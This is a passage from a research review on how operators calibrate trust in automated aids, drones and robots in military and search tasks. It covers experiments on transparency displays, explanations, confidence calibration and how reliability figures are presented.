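Both sets of estimates are above the true figure of 70%, probably because operators tend to choose the aid when it looks likely to succeed. In the simulations, the aid was right 77% to 82% of the time when the operator chose it. An estimate of 80% is therefore about right for those cases, but too high for an operator who must use the aid under all conditions.

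Lebiere and colleagues then simulated an attack that cut the aid's reliability from 70% to about 63%. They either spread the extra failures over the whole session or concentrated them in the first third.

| Share of cases in which the simulated operator chose the commander | Age of data shown | Number of sensors shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Failures spread over the session | 40% | 40% | 27% |
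| Failures in the first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |

The same number of failures reduced use of the aid more when they came early. Failures concentrated in the middle third had about the same effect as failures that were spread out, so timing mattered more than clustering.

This seems to conflict with Strickland and colleagues' finding that recent cases matter most, but the students in that study saw whether the aid was right every time, even when they rejected its advice. An operator who chooses the commander does not see what the aid would have done, so a bad first impression can go uncorrected. Lebiere and colleagues did not test the attacks on people, but if people behave the same way, operators who lose trust early may need to see the aid's answers on cases they handle without it.

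### Whether distrust spreads from one drone to others

An operator who supervises several drones also has to decide what one drone's failure implies about the rest. The Beta model could give each drone its own *a* and *b*, and represent the spread of distrust by counting part of one drone's failure against the others. If a fifth of the failure weight of 3 carried over, trust in each of the other drones would fall from 0.80 to 0.75.

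In a 2009 laboratory study by Keller and Rice, cited in Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, errors by unreliable components lowered trust in reliable ones. Participants described by de Visser and colleagues likewise gave three perfect drones lower ratings when a fourth was faulty.

Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested whether the pull-down effect occurs in experienced fighter pilots and found no significant evidence of it. They published the experiment as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, and Dolan (2024) describes it in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen active and retired pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator, each with four drones. In four scenarios, one drone made an error. According to Mator and Piper's plan for the study, the drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself.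 The pilots rated their trust in the drones and chose one to strike a ground target.

The error did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three drones. The researchers had also given some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this helped pilots tell them apart, but it had no significant effect. The pilots did report a higher workload with the unreliable drone.

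The pilots' experience may have helped them judge each drone separately, but the study did not include novices for comparison. Lagging in formation is also easy to attribute to a particular drone and may be weak evidence of whether the others can hit a target. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the experiment.

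Whether one drone's failure should lower a pilot's trust in the others depends on the cause. If a drone lags because of a damaged engine, the pilot has little reason to doubt the others, but if the cause is a software fault or jamming that affects all four, trust in all of them should fall. Pilots therefore need to know which drone failed and why.

Distrust can also pass between people. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model so that an operator's trust in a robot changes when a teammate reports their own trust in it, assuming teammates report honestly. An operator could then lose trust in a drone without having seen it fail.

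## Explanations and displays of an agent's reasoning

An operator who learns only whether an aid was right needs many cases to judge it. If the aid shows its reasons, the operator can judge a single recommendation, for example by noticing that the aid ignored a blocked road or relied on a broken camera. But reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

### The situation awareness-based agent transparency model

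*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written mainly by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what a display of an agent's reasoning should contain. In Endsley's theory of situation awareness, a person perceives the parts of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The model applies these steps to what an operator needs to know about an agent.

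| Level | What the display shows | Example from the building search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed action | Building clear; enter by the front door |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | No heat source or movement for 60 seconds; the front door has the shortest approach |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, the chance of success and its uncertainty | The team should cross the ground floor in four minutes; the thick rear wall may hide movement |

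An operator does not always need all three levels. With only seconds to decide, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough.

Chen and colleagues expect a good display to help operators accept more of the agent's correct recommendations and override more of its wrong ones. A display that reveals an unreliable agent's weaknesses should lower trust in it, so they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. They expect extra information to increase workload unless the software also does some of the operator's calculations, such as estimating a plan's chance of success.

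### Choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions. Participants also received messages about patrols, vehicles and the commander's intentions, some of which affected the choice of plan.

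The experiment compared three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and sensor coverage, in text and in a diagram. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The table uses figures from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency. The first row is derived from the differences the review reports between displays, and the last two columns are derived from the other two and the agent's error rate.

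| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right choices overall | Plan A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Always accepting Plan A would have been right in 62.5% of missions, and participants did better than that with every display. The displays changed which recommendations people accepted, but they chose Plan A about equally often with all three, so the agreement fraction would have shown almost no effect. Response times and reported workload did not differ between displays, even though some gave more information.

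Adding the agent's reasons to the display improved both rates. Adding its uncertainty mainly helped participants reject wrong plans, perhaps because they could see which part of the plan to question. With the fullest display, participants both trusted the agent's suggestions more and made better decisions than with the plans alone.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar task in which participants defended a base. More transparency again improved their use of the agent's advice without slowing decisions or adding to workload. But people do not necessarily like the displays that help them most. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested another vehicle-management interface and found that performance rose when the display included uncertainty, while usability ratings appeared to fall.

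### A display that contains the aid's mistakes

Mercado and colleagues' agent sometimes chose the wrong plan, but the supporting information it displayed was always accurate. When an aid's assessment of the situation is wrong, the reasons it displays will contain the same mistake. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this harder case with 131 Australian undergraduates, who could earn up to A$30 for good performance.

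In each of 200 missions, students had 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. They had to consider travel time, fuel use and how easy each vehicle was to discover, along with conditions such as rain that changed these figures. A simulated aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. After each mission, students learned whether the aid and their own choice were right.

A basic display showed how much weight the aid gave each factor. A detailed display also showed how the aid calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions it included. If the aid left out rain, its graph had no rain symbol, so a student could find the error by comparing the graph with the map. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so students could not simply reject every plan with a mistake.

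The table gives results for the 64 students who saw no confidence information. The overall accuracy with the aid can be calculated from the first two rows.

| | Practice without the aid | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted | – | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong plans rejected | – | 72% | 73% |
| Right choices overall | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| Decision time | 14.0 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
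| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | – | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The detailed display made students faster and more accurate, but almost all of the improvement came from accepting correct plans. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong plans, even though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues describe the students as better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more biased towards agreeing.

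With the basic display, students were no more accurate than they had been without any aid. With the detailed display, they were slightly more accurate than either the aid alone, which was right 75% of the time, or students alone. The comparison with unaided students is rough because their accuracy was measured over only 20 practice missions at the start.

Another 67 students also saw accurate labels showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%. Even so, this group did about as well overall as the group without the labels, at 83% with the basic display and 87% with the detailed one.

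The students paid attention to the labels. They rejected 74% of the wrong plans that the aid was somewhat confident in, but only 64% of those it was highly confident in. They also accepted more of the correct plans when it was highly confident (91% compared with 87%), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected low confidence to prompt a closer look at the detailed display, but found no such effect.

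The students in this group could have used the labels better by accepting every highly confident recommendation and working out the rest alone. If they had worked alone with the 82% accuracy they had in practice, they would have been right 86% of the time overall, compared with their 83% with the basic display.

The two vehicle experiments had different results on whether explanations help people catch errors. One likely reason is that the errors had different sources. Mercado and colleagues' participants could compare information from patrols or the commander with an accurate account of the agent's reasons. The Australian students had to find mistakes in a tidy graph, which sometimes also put a green border around the worse vehicle. The students also started with a higher rate of rejecting wrong plans (72% compared with 55%), which left less room for improvement.

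### When another detail makes people less careful

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that adding one detail to an explanation could cancel its benefit. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from command. An agent recommended route changes, and four of its six recommendations in each scenario were correct.

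One group of participants saw only that the agent recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared, and the message did not help participants judge whether it had.

In the first experiment, the map showed participants what was happening on their current route but not on the alternative. Participants who saw the reason for each recommendation accepted fewer wrong ones than those who saw only the recommendation. Also showing the age of the report made participants more complacent again.

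In the second experiment, the map covered both routes. Participants could compare the routes themselves, so they needed the agent's reasons less, and those reasons made little difference to complacency. When participants saw the age of the report, they decided faster and performed worse, which suggests that it still made them less careful.

Bhaskara reports that trust in the convoy task was lowest among people who saw only the reason, the group that accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, and highest among those who also saw the report's age. The pattern was weak, but it was the opposite of the one in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. A designer who chose the message with the highest trust ratings would have picked a worse one.

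The age of data can be a distraction, but in Lebiere and colleagues' search task it indicated when the aid was likely to fail, and operators could learn this connection from experience. A number on a display is useful if the operator knows what it implies for the decision.

### Reliability and reasons in a squad robot

The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment on whether explanations protect trust after a mistake. Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a small ground robot on a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but some of the robots occasionally misinterpreted an event and did the wrong thing.

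Every robot displayed its actions, the main reasons for them and the results it expected. In some trials, the display also included the logic behind its decisions. This extra information did not prevent people from losing trust when the robot made a mistake. After a mistake, they rated the robot as less reliable even if it made no further errors, and the ratings recovered only slowly. They also stayed less confident in their own assessments than people who had never seen a mistake.

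The extra reasoning did raise trust in how the robot collected and filtered information. This narrow effect makes sense if the display gave people good reason to think that the robot's sensors worked but its decision-making did not.

Participants only observed and rated the robots. The experiment therefore shows that a record of errors affected stated trust more than additional reasoning did, but it did not test whether the reasoning would have helped anyone decide when to overrule the robot. It also compared an already full explanation with a more detailed one, so it provides little evidence about a robot that offers no explanation.

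### A robot that leaves the agreed route

A robot that does something unexpected without explaining it can lose a person's trust, even if it has made no mistake. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested whether an explanation prevents this. Their 82 participants, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. They had to reach a drop zone before a helicopter arrived with supplies, and count the red and blue barrels along the way, which might be explosive devices.

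Participants first watched a video of the planned route and learned that they had to keep to it, because the team had coordinated it with the helicopter pilot. In a training mission, the robot followed the plan and crossed a river by a bridge. In the main mission, it left the route and headed towards a dried-up part of the river. Participants could not see the river at that point.

For half of the participants, the robot gave spoken updates throughout both missions. When it turned, it said that it was taking a faster route because the river had dried up. For the other half, it turned without speaking. At the end, some participants in each group read on the screen that they had arrived two minutes early. The rest read that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed.

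Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a 7-point scale four times during the main mission. Their ratings averaged 5.1 with the updates and 4.3 without them.

| Point in the main mission | Advantage of the robot that gave updates |
|---|---|
| Before the turn | No significant difference |
| Just after the turn | 1.2 points |
| Just before the outcome | 1.0 point |
| After the outcome | 0.8 points |

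Ratings of the silent robot fell when it left the route, while ratings of the robot that gave updates stayed stable. The updates made no difference in training, when the robot behaved as expected. They also had no significant effect on reported workload or on how accurately participants counted barrels.

Kox and colleagues expected the explanation to soften the effect of failure, but the outcome changed people's ratings of the robot about equally with and without updates. After learning the outcome, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Success also repaired much of the damage from the silent turn. The 1.6-point difference may slightly overstate the effect of the outcome, because the two groups already differed in how benevolent they thought the robot was before they learned the outcome.

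Only one robot spoke, so the voice itself may have affected trust. Kox and colleagues think this unlikely because the routine updates had no effect in training. Their design still doesn't show which part of the message mattered at the turn, because no participant saw a robot that announced the change without giving a reason. A robot that said only "right turn" might have kept some of the trust by showing that the turn was deliberate.

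### Calibration or only higher trust

The explanation clearly kept trust higher. However, the experiment did not measure how much trust the robot deserved after the turn, so it is unclear whether the explanation made trust better calibrated.

The robot gave the same explanation whether the riverbed turned out to be passable or full of quicksand, so in this experiment the explanation didn't indicate whether the new route would work. Trust still stayed stable in both cases. The route failed for half the participants. If the robot's changes of plan usually failed that often, the drop in trust when it turned without explaining might have been closer to calibrated than the stable trust when it explained.

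Participants who heard the explanation still had some reason to keep trusting the robot, though not to assume that the crossing would be safe. A robot that turns without warning might have a faulty navigation system, and an explanation makes a fault less likely. A robot that can detect a dry river and plan around it is also more capable than one that can only follow a fixed path.

An explanation should raise trust to the extent that it accompanies good decisions more often than bad ones. Suppose a robot leaves its route 100 times, and the new route works 60 times and fails 40 times.

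| How often the robot gives a clear reason | Explained routes that work | Explained routes that fail | Chance that an explained route works |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 90% of good routes and 30% of bad ones | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| For 90% of both | 54 | 36 | 60% |

A clear reason from the first robot should raise the operator's estimate from 60% to 82%, but a reason from the second should not change the estimate, however sensible it sounds. An operator who has heard only one explanation cannot tell which robot they are working with.

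A test of calibration would have to include good and bad reasons and let participants act on them. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, participants had to stay close to the robot and could not refuse the new route, so the experiment measured stated trust and not reliance. Kox and colleagues suggest that later studies should give people a choice. They also suggest that robots should ask permission before leaving a plan, or that teams should agree beforehand when a robot may do so.

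### The cost of checking

An explanation can increase reliance on wrong advice in several ways. It draws attention to the evidence for a recommendation and may leave out the evidence against it. Its detail can also make the aid seem competent, or make operators feel they have checked the answer when they have only read it. Some experiments have found overall harm. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency led people to accept more wrong advice from an aid for uncrewed vehicles and made them worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

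Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain by checking. On this view, many explanations fail because reading and verifying them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. A path drawn through the maze, for example, is easy to check because a wrong one has to cross a wall. Participants also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more money for a correct one.

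The same reasoning applies to the building search. Let *r* be the aid's accuracy, *k* the share of its errors that a check reveals, *L* the time that an overlooked error wastes and *C* the time a check takes. Checking saves time on average if:

(1 − *r*) × *k* × *L* > *C*

In the earlier example, an overlooked error wasted 60 minutes. If the aid is right 99% of the time, a check that finds every error saves an average of 36 seconds. The table shows how different explanations could change whether a check is worth making.

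| What the operator does | Errors found | Time per check | Average time saved by finding errors | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies all the images without an explanation | 100% | 120 seconds | 36 seconds | No |
| Looks at the windows that the aid has marked as doubtful | 100% | 20 seconds | 36 seconds | Yes |
| Does the same, but the aid marks the right window only half the time | 50% | 20 seconds | 18 seconds | No |
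| Reads an explanation that they cannot verify | 0% | 20 seconds | 0 seconds | No |

Explanations that make checking cheaper are particularly valuable with a very reliable aid, because operators otherwise have little reason to check it.

This account fits several of the results above. In Wright and colleagues' study, the agent's reasons helped when participants lacked information about the alternative route, but did little once they could compare the routes on a map. In an experiment by Gegoff and others, which Tatasciore and colleagues also cite, participants knew how reliable the aid was before each block of missions. A detailed display helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high, as one would expect if they thought the display was not worth studying when the aid was reliable.

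The Australian students' results are harder to explain. The aid was wrong in a quarter of missions and the students had a financial reason to get the answer right, yet the detailed display did not make them better at rejecting wrong plans. They may have found comparing the graph with the map too laborious. They may also have used the graph mainly to decide faster, and agreeing with it may have become a habit.

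The effort of checking therefore doesn't fully explain why operators skip checks. The formula assumes that operators know how often the aid fails and how many errors a check would reveal, but most have to guess at both. A person who thinks an aid is right 99% of the time when it is right 90% of the time will skip checks worth making, even if they weigh the effort against the benefit rationally.

### Which explanations help

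Kox and colleagues cite two studies that compared explanations. In one, on unexpected robot behaviour, explanations of why something happened protected trust best. In the other, an experiment on automated driving, explanations strengthened trust more when they came before an event than after it. Explaining before the event may also give the operator time to intervene. Neither result shows that people trusted the machine more when it was right than when it was wrong.

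More detailed explanations may help most in difficult cases. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* studied people who diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI. Participants performed worse when the evidence left more doubt about the cause, and the more advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases. This fits the cost account if the explanations helped people interpret evidence they would otherwise have struggled with.

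Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compared types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator. They measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. A design that does well on one of these measures may not do well on the others. Uncertainty information, for example, improved performance but seemed to make the vehicle-management interface less usable.

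In the squad robot experiments, the display with the most information was not always the best either. Bhaskara describes an earlier study in that project in which people understood the robot's reasoning and its expected results best when the display included predicted outcomes. Adding uncertainty did not improve their understanding further, and their trust was highest when the display showed predicted outcomes without uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that trust did not increase further when the interface included uncertainty. An operator who learns of a real doubt has a reason to trust the agent less, so this result is not necessarily a fault.

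### Reasoning that the operator cannot check

In most of these experiments, an operator could in principle follow the agent's reasoning, which involved only a few factors such as fuel, speed and fog. Operators cannot follow the reasoning of many current systems. Suppose the aid in the building search uses a neural network to interpret radar echoes from behind a wall. It displays "clear" and highlights the echoes that most influenced this answer. The operator cannot tell the echo of a person from that of a water pipe, so the highlighting does not help the operator find the aid's errors.

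This case is the last row of the cost table, where *k* is zero. A shorter or clearer explanation would take less time to read, but it still wouldn't help the operator judge whether the answer is right. The explanation may even leave them worse off if they treat the highlighting as confirmation and stop looking at the thermal image, which they can interpret.

Kox and colleagues hope that large language models will let people question a robot and understand its decisions better. Dialogue could help an operator find a fact to check, such as when the robot last scanned the riverbed. But a language model can also produce a convincing reason for a wrong answer, and the reason may not describe how the system reached that answer. In the experiments with scripted agents, the researchers chose both the agent's actions and the reasons it displayed, so they could make the two match.

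An operator who cannot follow a neural network's reasoning can still check what went into it. The display could show how old the scan is, whether all the sensors are working, and whether engineers tested the aid on walls this thick. These facts can reveal that the aid is working in conditions its track record does not cover, though they do not prove that its answer is right.

Operators can also check the aid by its predictions. If the aid predicts no movement for the next 30 seconds and a curtain then moves, the operator has a reason to hold the team back. A single correct prediction is weak evidence, since an empty room and a person standing still would look the same. But over many buildings, the operator could learn whether the aid's predictions are usually correct, even without understanding its reasoning.

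## Confidence and uncertainty information

An operator who cannot follow an aid's reasoning may still be able to use its confidence figures. A confidence figure can vary with each building the aid assesses, whereas an overall accuracy of 90% is the same for all of them, so confidence can help the operator identify the answers that most need a second look.

### Calibration and separation

Confidence calibration is how closely an aid's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Engineers can check it by grouping the aid's past answers by stated confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. The table shows an invented record for the aid in the building search.

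| Stated confidence | Buildings | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 470 | 94% | 4 points too high |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% | None |
| 70% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 10 points too low |

The average gap, weighted by the number of buildings in each row, is:

(500 × 4 + 300 × 0 + 200 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 4 percentage points

The aid's average confidence and overall accuracy are both 90%, so comparing them would miss that it is underconfident about some buildings and overconfident about others. For example, an operator who is 75% sure that someone is inside a building would overrule the aid if it called the building clear with 70% confidence, even though the aid is right about 80% of the buildings it rates this way.

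An aid can also be perfectly calibrated without helping the operator choose what to doubt. Suppose Aid A displays 90% confidence for every building, while Aid B displays 99% for some and 54% for others. All these figures are accurate, but only Aid B's show the operator which results are more doubtful.

| Per 1,000 buildings | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% for all | 99% for 800, 54% for 200 |
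| Average gap | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers from the aid alone | 900 | 900 |
| Correct answers if a 70% accurate operator judges the buildings marked 54% | 900 | 932 |

The gain with Aid B depends on the operator still being right 70% of the time on those 200 buildings. If those buildings are hard for people too, the gain shrinks.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence separates its answers better. For example, if Aid B guessed at random on the 200 doubtful buildings, its own accuracy would fall to 89.2%, but the team would still get 932 right because the operator judges those buildings.

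People tend to take confidence figures at face value. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to pick which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants then saw an AI's answer with a confidence figure and could revise their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed between groups.

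| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice. Only 26% of people using the overconfident AI and 29% of those using the underconfident one noticed the mismatch. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although their behaviour did.

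### Confident errors in unfamiliar conditions

A typical image classifier scores each category it has learned and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It has no category for things unlike its training data, so an unfamiliar image can still produce a high percentage. Suppose engineers trained the building-search aid on thin walls, where faint radar echoes meant an empty room. A thick wall weakens every echo, so the aid's confidence in "clear" could rise when its radar no longer works.

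The US Air Force encountered a failure of this kind in 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned from images of a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, but was then given images of several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident, and he blamed the training data. These are round figures from a talk, but they show that a calibration check under one set of conditions may reveal little about calibration under another.

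*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research which found that large language models are overconfident too.

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that military coalitions will constantly meet unfamiliar conditions. Partners may assemble quickly against a new threat and bring models trained on earlier operations. They will collect plenty of data but have little time to clean and label it. The situation will keep changing, and an enemy may tamper with the data. Because networks will be slow and unreliable, analysts will use whichever AI services they can reach, including some that belong to other countries.

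An analyst who cannot learn an aid's weaknesses through long use needs to adjust their trust case by case from the start, which Tomsett and colleagues call rapid trust calibration. They propose that aids display both the reasons for an answer and its uncertainty, because each can reveal errors that the other does not.

Their example is a camera that identifies enemy vehicles. In the first case, the explanation shows that the model relied on a vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so has reason to doubt the answer. In the second case, the vehicle has a pattern that was absent from the training data. An explanation could be meaningless because the model is comparing the vehicle with things it does not resemble. A warning that the image is unlike the training data would be more useful.

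The article presents an argument and reports no experiment. It acknowledges that the second warning is hard to produce. Some methods run many versions of a calculation to see how much the answers vary, which takes computing power that small field devices may lack. Engineers also struggle to check whether such warnings are accurate because they have no data from the conditions that should trigger them.

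### Different responses to chance and ignorance

A single percentage may not show whether uncertainty is aleatoric, which comes from chance, or epistemic, which comes from missing knowledge. Suppose the building-search aid displays 55% for two buildings. In the first, the thermal image shows a warm shape that could be a person or a boiler. The aid's training data included hundreds of similar images, and about half showed people, so 55% is a sound estimate. The operator should plan for both possibilities or use a different sensor.

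The second building has metal cladding, which the aid has never encountered. The 55% therefore has no basis, so the operator should ignore it and judge from other evidence. They should also report the case so that engineers can collect data on similar buildings.

Professionals seem to want displays that reflect this difference. LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs what an AI should show when it refers a case to them. The clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options when the medical evidence supported several treatments, but leaned towards seeing no recommendation when the AI had seen too few similar patients. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show that either display leads to better decisions.

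### Taking the more confident answer

If an operator and an aid both state accurate confidence and make independent errors, they can settle disagreements by taking the more confident answer. Suppose the operator is 90% sure of half their answers and 50% sure of the rest. With Aid B, this rule would produce 936 correct answers in 1,000. The aid would get 792 right among the 800 buildings it marks 99%. Of the other 200, the operator would decide the 100 they were 90% sure about and get 90 right, and the aid would decide the remaining 100 and get 54 right.

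*Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule with 100 online participants. In each of 100 trials, participants drove two simulated robots through a narrow doorway and judged which one responded with less delay. The software adjusted the difference in delay, up to a tenth of a second, to keep participants' accuracy near 70%. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw the answer and confidence of a simulated aid that was also 70% accurate, and then gave a final answer. The researchers compared these final answers with the answers the rule would have chosen.

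The aid's confidence ratings came from people who had done the task earlier. The researchers based one version on people whose confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, and the other on people whose confidence barely did. Nguyen and colleagues call the two versions well calibrated and poorly calibrated, but the difference is in metacognitive sensitivity.

With the well-calibrated aid, the rule was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 60.2% when participants made the final decision. The paper also reports that the rule was right 75.0% of the time with the same aid and 70.5% with the poorly calibrated one. The 64.3% and 60.2% figures probably cover only the trials in which the participant and the aid disagreed. Two independent partners who are each right 70% of the time are both right in 49% of trials and disagree in 42%. Settling 64.3% of those disagreements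 correctly would give an overall accuracy of 76%, close to the reported 75.0%.

On that reading, the rule added about 5 percentage points with the well-calibrated aid and almost nothing with the poorly calibrated one. The poorly calibrated aid was often highly confident when it was wrong, so the rule let it overrule correct people. Nguyen and colleagues say that such an aid hurts the team. They cite simulated pairings in which the better partner alone did slightly better than the rule, but the test statistic (1.15) is too small to rule out chance.

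The poorly calibrated aid misled participants when they made the final decision themselves. Of their changes, 28% were corrections and 26% were switches to a wrong answer, compared with 43% and 11% for participants with the well-calibrated aid.

The rule also depends on the person's confidence. The researchers excluded 20 of the 100 participants from the analysis because they were less than 65% accurate or gave nearly the same confidence rating throughout. A military unit could not exclude such people so easily. In the 2026 study *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people's confidence only weakly distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, scoring 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance on a measure where 0 means that confidence carries no information.

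People may also be overconfident in general, in which case the rule would let them overrule the aid too often. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy in their analysis depends only on the AI's confidence. It uses the AI's prediction when confidence is high and sends uncertain cases to people, who also see the prediction. In a search, that policy would give the operator no chance to catch the confident errors that the aid makes in unfamiliar conditions.

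### Explanations for an uncertain diagnosis

In the spacecraft experiment *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, explanations that gave likelihoods as numbers and justified them in detail helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain. Participants worked with an AI agent called Daphne in two sessions, one with these explanations and one with a basic display that described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words. Each session included both fairly certain and uncertain diagnoses.

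The larger benefit in uncertain cases supports Tomsett and colleagues' proposal to show reasons and uncertainty together. But the advanced display changed two things at once, so the improvement could have come from the numbers, the justifications or both.

An earlier experiment by the same team, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason for caution. It assigned 30 people to an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Explanations improved people's performance and raised their trust. The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust, though with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one.

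### Which probabilities to show

Many aids cannot produce a reliable confidence figure for each case, but their designers can still tell operators how often the aid is right in general. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of doing so. Sixty university students kept a swarm of simulated drones level while looking for people in the drones' photographs. A detector helped them by sounding an alarm when it found someone. Each student used two detectors, one better than the other.

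| Information | What it answers | Weaker detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | How often is the detector right? | 74% | 90% |
| Predictive value of an alarm | After an alarm, how likely is a threat? | 54% | 78% |
| Predictive value of silence | After silence, how likely is it that there is no threat? | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | If there is a threat, how likely is an alarm? | 87% | 93% |
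| Correct rejection rate | If there is no threat, how likely is silence? | 69% | 89% |

One group saw the overall reliability, another saw the two predictive values, and a third saw the hit and correct rejection rates. Opening the photographs took students away from steering, so needless checks lowered their scores.

| Information shown | Silence accepted without checking (weaker, better detector) | Total score out of 15 (weaker, better detector) |
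|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 47%, 80% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84%, 91% | 11.0, 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38%, 60% | 9.9, 11.4 |

Students who saw the hit and correct rejection rates checked silent detectors most often and had the lowest total scores. They found threats about as well as the others but steered worse. Predictive values made students much more willing to leave a silent detector unchecked, but these students did not have significantly better total scores than those who saw only the overall reliability. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the three groups.

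Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as targets, so they count accepting 91% of silences as close to the ideal of 97%. This is doubtful, because an operator cannot tell which 3 silences in 100 are missed threats. If the operator has no other way to tell silences apart, the best policy is to check all of them or none, depending on how much time and effort a check takes and how bad a missed threat would be.

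Earlier studies that Du and colleagues review had mixed results. In a 2009 combat identification experiment, an aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but its answer of "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. Telling participants how reliable an answer was improved their trust and reliance. In a 2017 sonar task, rings showing the likelihood of a target did not help people distinguish targets from noise.

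### Misread figures

People often confuse the chance of an alarm when there is a threat with the chance of a threat when there is an alarm. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport detector that correctly classifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags, where 1% of bags contain a threat. Among 10,000 bags, it would sound 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. About 16% of its alarms would be real, so an officer who assumed that an alarm meant a 95% chance of a threat would overestimate that chance about sixfold.

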